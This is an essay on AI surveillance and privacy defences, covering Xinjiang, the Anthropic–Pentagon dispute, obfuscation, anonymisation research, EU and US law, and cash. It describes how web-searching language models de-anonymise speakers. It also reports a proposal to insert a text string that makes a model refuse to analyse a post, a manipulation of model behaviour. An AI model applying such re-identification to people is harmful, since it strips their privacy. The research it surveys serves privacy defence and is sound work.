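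China has gone furthest in using surveillance to control people. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, reports estimates that China has over half of the world's surveillance cameras, many with face recognition. In Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, cameras at checkpoints compare faces with photographs that police took at compulsory "health checks", and the system records when a Uyghur reaches the edge of the neighbourhood. Some residents must install a phone app that alerts police to Arabic script or verses of the Quran. Elsewhere in China, cameras that classify a face as Uyghur can set off an alarm. None of this requires a language model, but one would let the police monitor people's writing as thoroughly as cameras already track their movements.

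### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, a public dispute broke out over who may use AI to read such data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would contract with the US Defense Department only if the government agreed not to use Claude for domestic surveillance of US citizens. In March, Yank-Jacobs (2026) wrote in *The age of spying* that the dispute was partly about this condition. He cites reporting in *The Atlantic* that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches. This account of the department's intentions comes from the press rather than from the department itself.

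A few weeks before the clash, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI makes broader collection more attractive to a government. Previously there was too much material to sort through, but AI could transcribe and interpret all of it and build a picture of each citizen.

Garrison Lovely, McKenzie's guest, thought the public was focusing on the wrong dispute. US agencies can buy location and browsing data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and they hold communications collected under Section 702, a foreign intelligence law. If one company refuses to analyse this material, another can take the contract. Anthropic's condition could therefore keep Claude out of domestic surveillance without stopping the surveillance.

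### The investigators' case

In nearly 80% of the US tax authority's criminal investigations, the main subject appeared in suspicious activity reports, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Guy Ficco, who heads those investigations, called such data "often the first signal that something isn't right". But the percentage does not show how many cases began with a report, because banks and tax investigators are likely to suspect the same people anyway.

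The $991 million returned to fraud victims since 2015, which the law firm Olarte Moure cites from FinCEN's annual report, is more direct evidence. The smuggling reports also seem to track real activity, since they fell by 62% between 2024 and 2025 as illegal border crossings declined. But the decline doesn't show whether any particular customer deserved suspicion. McKenzie, a critic of the database, grants that the United States went twenty years without another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, and counts that as a partial success for trading privacy for security.

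This is a reasonable case for keeping the reports and searching them when there is a suspect, but a much weaker one for having a machine read everyone's reports. The extra cases it would find are unknown, and it would produce many false leads.

### Whether watching back restores the balance

If surveillance is here to stay, Brin's remedy is to let people watch those who watch them. Geer repeated Schneier's objection to this but changed its meaning by making new information the exponent, where Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, had used existing power.

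Suppose information is worth I^P to its holder, where I is the amount of information and P is the power the holder already has. Doubling the information then doubles its worth to someone with P = 1 but multiplies it by eight for someone with P = 3. In Geer's version, equal data would bring equal power, so Brin's remedy would work if people could obtain the data, while in Schneier's version it would fail even if they could.

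Schneier gives the example of a police officer who demands a person's identification. The officer can use the name to search databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list. A citizen who learns the officer's name can do nothing comparable. The example is persuasive without the formula, which is only a metaphor because Schneier did not measure anything.

Another of Schneier's examples supports Brin's argument. Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old arrested over a shooting in 2005, secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. Schneier concluded that forcing openness on governments is generally good but forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad.

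Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, asked who would decide which people count as powerful enough to watch. He argued that the powerful would control the definition and exploit every exception. Besides relying on citizens' organisations, he wanted to set elites against one another, for example unions against management. He also compared privacy to manners in a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop because others would see them. Paper screens between the tables, he argued, would only help the eavesdroppers. But the analogy assumes that the person being watched can catch the watcher, which people can't do when a model reads their bank reports.

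Brin's argument in *Can We Save Freedom by Hiding?* (2015) bears directly on Geer's test of privacy. He wrote that elites will always be better than ordinary people at planting false data, and that analysis of writing style will expose people who use pseudonyms. The de-anonymisation experiments partly support his second claim, though the models could use what people disclosed as well as how they wrote.

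AI can also help people under surveillance. McKenzie used to write letters for people in disputes with their banks, citing the right regulation and deadline, and a chatbot can now do this for anyone. One reader asked an AI to appeal an insurer's refusal to pay for an MRI scan the way McKenzie would, and later thanked him. But a citizen who uses the same model as an agency still has less power, because only the agency has the database and the authority to make arrests.

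Ten years after the RSA speech, Geer returned to the ownership of data in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (McGraw, Geer and Figueroa, 2024). The essay describes a "data feudalism" in which a few companies fence off what was once an open internet. Ordinary people supply the data under what the essay calls coerced consent, and rivals cannot build comparable models without that data. The essay is about training data, but the same applies to surveillance. Capable models spread quickly and anyone can download one, but a national archive of licence plates or bank reports stays with its owner.

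The essay's view of language models is dated. According to the essay, their output only appears to come from reasoning, and a model "can predict anything but knows nothing". Two years later, the models that Wen and Li tested followed clues across the web to identify anonymous speakers. Better models strengthen the argument about concentration, because exclusive data are worth more to an owner who can use models to analyze all of the data.

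### Automated enforcement

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, considers what happens when the state can act on what it learns without many people's cooperation. Rulers have always needed officers, who can refuse orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, soldiers entered the National Assembly but did not fire on the unarmed people who resisted them. One soldier backed down after an opposition spokeswoman seized his rifle and asked whether he was ashamed. Shame would not make a police robot back down. An automated system also needs fewer workers, so there are fewer people who might reveal what it does.

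Tokson adds that pervasive cameras, even without robots, could give police grounds to arrest nearly anyone, since almost everyone speeds or jaywalks at some point. Officials could then choose their targets for political reasons. Using AI to read financial reports inexpensively creates the same opportunity. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest once security agencies acquire AI surveillance. Governments that buy such systems may also be suppressing protest in other ways, so the evidence does not yet show how much the technology contributes.

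*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* gives a reason to doubt that these systems make rulers secure. Any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is low, the government punishes many loyal people and provokes a backlash, while a high threshold misses real opponents. The article cites China as a government that has swung between the two. This tradeoff constrains a ruler who fears a backlash, but it does little to protect the people wrongly punished while the threshold is low.

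### Machines that reveal only the answer

AI could also make some surveillance less intrusive. A guard who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything else in it, but a sniffer dog reveals only whether there are explosives. At airports, software turned body scans that showed passengers naked into cartoon outlines that marked any suspicious object. If a model read bank reports and passed on only those that met a strict test, no person would read about most customers.

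Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method, can go further. It lets several parties process scrambled data together and learn the result without seeing one another's records, as long as at least one of them follows the rules. Researchers in Estonia used it to study whether students who work are less likely to graduate, without obtaining the education or tax records. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed a similar approach for police hunting a bank robber. It would list only the phones that were near every robbery and keep the phone companies' other records hidden.

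A sniffer dog protects privacy because its search reveals only whether it smells what it was trained to detect. With a language model, which can answer almost any question, the protection depends on who decides what it may be asked. The cryptographic search has the same weakness because it would work just as well for listing the phones present at every demonstration.

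## Which protections can still work

### Misrepresentation

People who have no say in how an institution analyzes its data can still try to make the data wrong. Geer listed ways to do this in the Black Hat keynote, including several mild ones. Shoppers can swap loyalty cards at random with like-minded people. Anyone can keep many online identities instead of one, or use Tor, a network that hides where web traffic comes from, "for no reason at all".

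When shoppers swap loyalty cards, the shop still records every purchase, but each card's history now mixes several households. Swapping fails if they pay with bank cards in their own names. Separate identities keep records from being linked. Using Tor without needing it mainly helps other people. If 1 person in 1,000 uses Tor, a watcher learns about 10 bits of information from knowing that someone does, but if 1 in 10 uses it, the watcher learns only about 3.3 bits.

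A single lie can defeat a simple search. In the earlier example, three attributes narrowed a million people to about one. If the person lied about one of them, a watcher who requires all three to match will rule out the right person, and anyone left will be the wrong one. A more careful watcher will accept anyone who matches two of the three, which keeps the right person in the pool along with about 350 others.

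The more data a watcher has, the more of it a person must falsify to avoid being identified. Suppose the watcher knows six independent attributes, each true of 1 person in 100. Someone who falsifies one still matches on five, and the expected number of strangers in a million who match at least as well is 0.0006. With two false attributes, that number is 0.15. With three, it rises to about 20, and the watcher can no longer tell the person apart from them.

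A language model may also notice when details conflict. If someone claims to live in Toronto but complains about making a hook turn, a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, on the way to work, one of the two details must be misleading. The complaint is more believable because few people would think to fake it.

Brunton and Nissenbaum (2015), in *A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest*, describe a related practice called obfuscation, adding ambiguous or misleading information to interfere with surveillance. Their simplest example is chaff, the foil-backed paper strips that aircraft dropped in the Second World War. Each strip was half as long as the radar's wavelength, so the operator's screen filled with false aircraft. The strips soon fell, but by then the plane had passed. They say obfuscation works "only in context" and its strength is harder to calculate than that of encryption. Hiding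 from a permanent archive is much harder than hiding a plane, because the false data must keep misleading people for as long as anyone keeps the record.

### Tests on photographs and text

The protection from photo cloaking may not last. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that alters a photograph too slightly for people to notice. A face recogniser trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong features and fails to recognise the person in an ordinary photograph. A year later Evani Radiya-Dixit, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, that a company could defeat Fawkes by waiting for newer recognition models, which could handle pictures that had fooled older ones. Users could not improve the cloaking on copies that companies had already downloaded.

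People's writing can reveal who they are through its style as well as its content. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a Reddit experiment in which a program's top eight candidates included the true author 2% of the time when the program had one comment and 93% of the time when it had 16. Most tools that disguise style rewrite each text separately, so faint habits survive in all of them and become clear when the texts are analyzed together.

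Ma and colleagues' program writes several versions of every text and chooses among them with the whole account in view. It divides a user's texts into two bundles and gives each candidate version c a score:

L(c) = α × s_partner(c) − (1 − α) × s_crowd(c)

Here s_partner is the similarity between the bundle containing c and the same user's other bundle, s_crowd is its similarity to the closest bundles by other users, and α sets the balance between them. Low scores are better, so the program tends to select versions that make a user's texts less like each other and more like other people's. In tests with 250 users at a time, it made accounts harder to link than earlier tools did, while keeping most of the meaning. But it suits someone who releases many texts at once, since a person who has posted for years cannot choose new versions of comments that others have copied.

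*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a program that rewrites text to make the speaker harder to identify. The paper applies it to 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which a web-searching model had already identified the speaker or a small group that included the speaker. AURA uses a model with web access to list the details that could identify someone, then masks the passages containing them and writes vaguer replacements. Other models then check what an attacker could still infer and how much useful content has been lost.

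Three attacking models identified between zero and seven of the 53 speakers after AURA's rewriting. They identified 10 to 12 after an earlier language-model rewriter had edited the text, and 26 to 40 after ordinary software had removed names and similar identifiers. AURA kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve. It did as well with models that users can run on their own machines, although it still needed a web-searching model to find the risky details.

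Removing identifying details from text should protect people for longer than cloaking their photographs. A cloaked photograph still contains the face, which stays hidden only while the recogniser has the weakness that the cloak exploits. If an interview says "a coastal city" instead of "Halifax", a stronger model cannot read the missing word, though it may infer more from the details that remain.

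*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) argues that anonymising text only reduces what an attacker can use. It proposes an approach closer to cloaking, in which a string of text added to a post makes a language model refuse to analyse it. But a watcher can delete the string or switch to a model that does not refuse.

### Who benefits from lying

Some forms of misrepresentation help fraudsters much more than others. A shopper who swaps loyalty cards deprives the shop of little more than its knowledge of who bought what, while someone who gives an insurer a false medical history takes money. Geer's list also includes keeping an inventory of misconfigured web servers to send traffic through, which means using other people's machines without permission. He pointed out that governments use witness protection to give false identities to people who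 have helped them. This shows that a false identity can be legitimate, but there an official decides who gets one.

Brunton and Nissenbaum consider the objections that obfuscation pollutes useful databases and lets some people use free services that depend on honest users' data. How much damage false entries do depends on the database. Those in a disease register could harm patients, but in an advertising profile they mostly waste an advertiser's money.

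They recommend obfuscation particularly to people who cannot opt out of surveillance, but these people are often the least able to practise it. Programs like AURA reduce the skill required, since the user only has to supply a text, but they do not help a Uyghur whose face a camera compares with a police photograph.

### The right to be forgotten

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still returned links to them. In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Google Spain* case that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name when the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The search engine may refuse if the public has a stronger interest in finding the information, for instance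 because the person has a role in public life. The newspaper could keep the notices on its website.

The ruling therefore restores some practical obscurity without erasing the record. Geer endorsed it three months later, comparing being forgotten to moving to a new town to start over, and called the European right a "baby step". The phrase fits because removing a link does not stop sensors from recording or companies from combining data they already hold. Geer also argued that websites already decide what others can find by blocking links to their inner pages, and governments do so by controlling indexes, so individuals should be able to do the same on a small scale.

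*The Guardian* had argued in an editorial that no one has a right to be forgotten. Geer found this ironic because the newspaper had championed Snowden's revelations about lost privacy, but pointing out the irony does not answer the objection. The right to be forgotten makes true and lawful reporting harder to find, and a private company makes the first decision about each request. The exception for public figures only partly helps, since nobody knows which of today's private debtors will run for office in ten years.

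AI weakens the right further. A model with web access can search for the auction or the street instead of the man's name. A model may also have learned the fact in training, in which case there is no separate entry to delete. Retraining the model without the document would work but is expensive, and filtering its answers leaves the information in the model. In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint that OpenAI had declined to correct a public figure's date of birth in ChatGPT's answers. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could only block the information. Inferences are even harder to erase. If a model infers from someone's messages that they are ill, there is no page to remove from search results, and the person may never know they have grounds to complain.

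### Digital identity

Anyone who wants a company to forget them must first prove who they are, as Burt and Geer point out in *Flat Light*. The paper urges readers to embrace digital identification, which Geer had refused four years earlier.

The refusal was a response to the Obama administration's National Strategy for Trusted Identities in Cyberspace, which called for an "Identity Ecosystem" to authenticate people, organisations and devices. Geer reasoned that others can trust a digital identity only if nobody can fake it. The government wanted such identities to deliver services online and know who had done what. He asked whether a system of easy, secure, identity-based services differs at all from a surveillance system, given that the records last indefinitely. After "a good amount of waffling", he concluded that he did not want a single unfakeable identity. The campaign group Papers,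 Please! used this passage in *I don’t want a unitary, unfakeable identity* (2014) to answer people who ask what is wrong with showing ID.

*Flat Light* acknowledges that digital identification threatens free speech and anonymity. Burt and Geer expect it to speed up government payments and help detect fraud, but they base their case for it on two other arguments. The first is that people cannot control their data unless someone can establish which data are theirs. The second is that watchers can de-anonymise people so easily that an identification system already exists in practice. The "wrong actors" can already use it to identify people, while those who might act on a person's behalf cannot. Burt and Geer argue that since a formal system is coming anyway, opponents would do better to shape it.

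The two recommendations are partly compatible. Geer rejected one identity for everything, while *Flat Light* calls for proof of identity "during certain activities" and does not specify the design. Someone could hold several credentials, use each for a limited purpose, and show none for other activities.

The reasoning in *Flat Light* is harder to reconcile with Geer's 2014 position. If de-anonymisation is as easy as the paper assumes, people have already lost the capacity to misrepresent themselves that he wanted to keep. The assumption is also too strong. In Lermen and colleagues' test, the language models missed more than half of their targets at 99% precision. A formal identity system would therefore take away some protection that people still have, because they can hardly deny a credential that nobody can fake, whereas they can deny even a good guess.

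Since July 2025, pornography sites serving the UK have had to check that users are adults, often by estimating age from a face or asking for photo ID. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos from a contractor. People had submitted some of these photos to prove their age.

EU law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Using it is voluntary, and the wallet must let people reveal a single fact, such as being over 18, or use a pseudonym where the law does not require their name. Roughly four in five Europeans are adults, so proof of being over 18 carries about 0.3 bits of information, while singling out one person on Earth takes 33 bits. The wallet could satisfy both of Geer's positions, as long as websites do not start demanding names because the wallet makes them easy to give.

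### Limits on collection and on use

In *Flat Light*, Burt and Geer argue that the law should focus on how organisations use data. They call limits on collection "more useless every day", because people cannot avoid producing data and nobody can predict what it will reveal, but they do not dismiss such limits altogether. They want organisations to justify each use of a dataset for as long as they hold it, with security professionals, lawyers and data engineers enforcing the limits on use. They also want records of where data came from and how it has moved between databases, because without them nobody could tell whether a use was permitted.

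The EU's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, is a useful test of this advice. One of its strictest bans concerns collection. Nobody may use AI to build or enlarge a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the police get no exception. But the ban does not cover voice recordings, scraping without AI, or searches for particular people, and it does not seem to stop the police from using existing databases.

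The Act also restricts use by barring the police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, apart from listed exceptions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, police may not set up cameras at a busy festival to look for potential criminals, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Cameras can still record, and this ban does not cover running face recognition on the footage afterwards.

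Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* exempts the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. The ban also does not cover the kind of inference language models do best, such as guessing someone's politics from their posts, because this uses no biometric data.

The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it left existing obligations in place and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. But it delayed the duties for many high-risk systems, which can include biometric identification. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Until then, police who identify people from recorded footage face fewer of the Act's controls than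 its drafters intended.

American constitutional law mainly limits what information the government may acquire. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search, and so generally need a warrant, when they obtain seven days of a suspect's phone location records. Following someone used to be so expensive that people could reasonably expect the police not to track their every movement, and the Court in effect legally protected this form of practical obscurity.

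The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extends that protection to much shorter periods. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's location records. Google first supplied data without names for 19 users who had been within 150 metres in the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine and received two hours of their movements, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search. The majority disagreed because the police could choose those hours from a record of everywhere a phone had been, which it called "a virtual panopticon".

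The ruling leaves large gaps. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that the Court also did not address whether the government may buy such data from brokers. The ruling left in place the rule that customers have no constitutional protection for records they hand to a bank, so officials can still have a model read suspicious activity reports without a warrant.

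Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025 it moved location histories onto users' phones, and it says it can no longer carry out such searches. Other companies may hold similar records, but the change is good evidence against Burt and Geer's low opinion of limits on collection, because officials cannot misuse data that a company does not keep.

### Who could detect a breach

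Unlawful collection often leaves evidence that outsiders can find. A website's operators may notice a program downloading its photographs. The American company Clearview AI drew the attention of journalists, and then regulators, by scraping billions of faces and selling searches to police forces. Italy and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024.

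An agency can misuse lawfully held data with a single query on its own computer. Chatrie found out about the search because prosecutors used the results against him. Someone whom officials only added to a watch list would not find out this way.

*Flat Light* does not settle who would employ the professionals who monitor use. If the organisation employs them, the people in its files have no recourse against it and so, by Geer's own definition of trust, no reason to trust it. A convincing restriction would need a log that the organisation cannot alter and an outside body with the power to read it. Language models could make such a log more revealing, since an official who asks one to list everybody at a demonstration has written down the purpose of the search. European law may be moving away from such scrutiny. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights group EDRi, criticises the July amendments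 for weakening public transparency.

### Cash and other non-digital alternatives

*Flat Light* also calls for people to have "the effective capacity to forgo digital services altogether". Geer had used "effective capacity" in 2014 to describe people's ability to misrepresent themselves. Someone who can refuse the digital version of a service has less need to misrepresent themselves.

Geer makes the fuller case in *A Rubicon*, an early 2018 essay that argues from national security as well as freedom. Risk comes from dependence, and digital systems depend on one another in ways that nobody can fully trace, so one failure can bring down many. A spare copy helps when a part breaks by chance, but an intelligent attacker can exploit the same flaw in the copy. Protection against such an attacker requires a different mechanism, such as paper, a manual switch or cash. According to Geer, society has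 already paid for these alternatives and could not afford to rebuild them once they were gone.

Geer's main example is cash. At the time, Massachusetts was the only state that required merchants to accept it, though New Jersey, Rhode Island and Colorado have since passed similar laws. Burt and Geer add that Swedes were giving up cash so quickly that people who avoid digital money might soon have no money they could use, and that Hurricane Maria had much the same effect in Puerto Rico overnight.

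The security argument can persuade people who care little about privacy, but it protects less freedom than Geer wants. A government could satisfy it by keeping emergency banknotes and paper forms in storage while requiring digital identification in everyday life. Geer answers that unused alternatives decay. He cites pilots who lose their manual skills when they rely on automation, and a proposal in *Aviation Week* that crews should have to fly a minimum number of take-offs and landings by hand every six months.

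Cash prevents a bank or card company from recording a purchase, which protects the buyer better than trying to falsify the record later. A camera at the till can still recognise the buyer's face. Cash also protects people less as fewer of them use it, because the remaining users stand out, as Geer did when he withheld his phone number. Burt and Geer want a "base load" of regular users to keep cash usable, and those users also make one another harder to single out.
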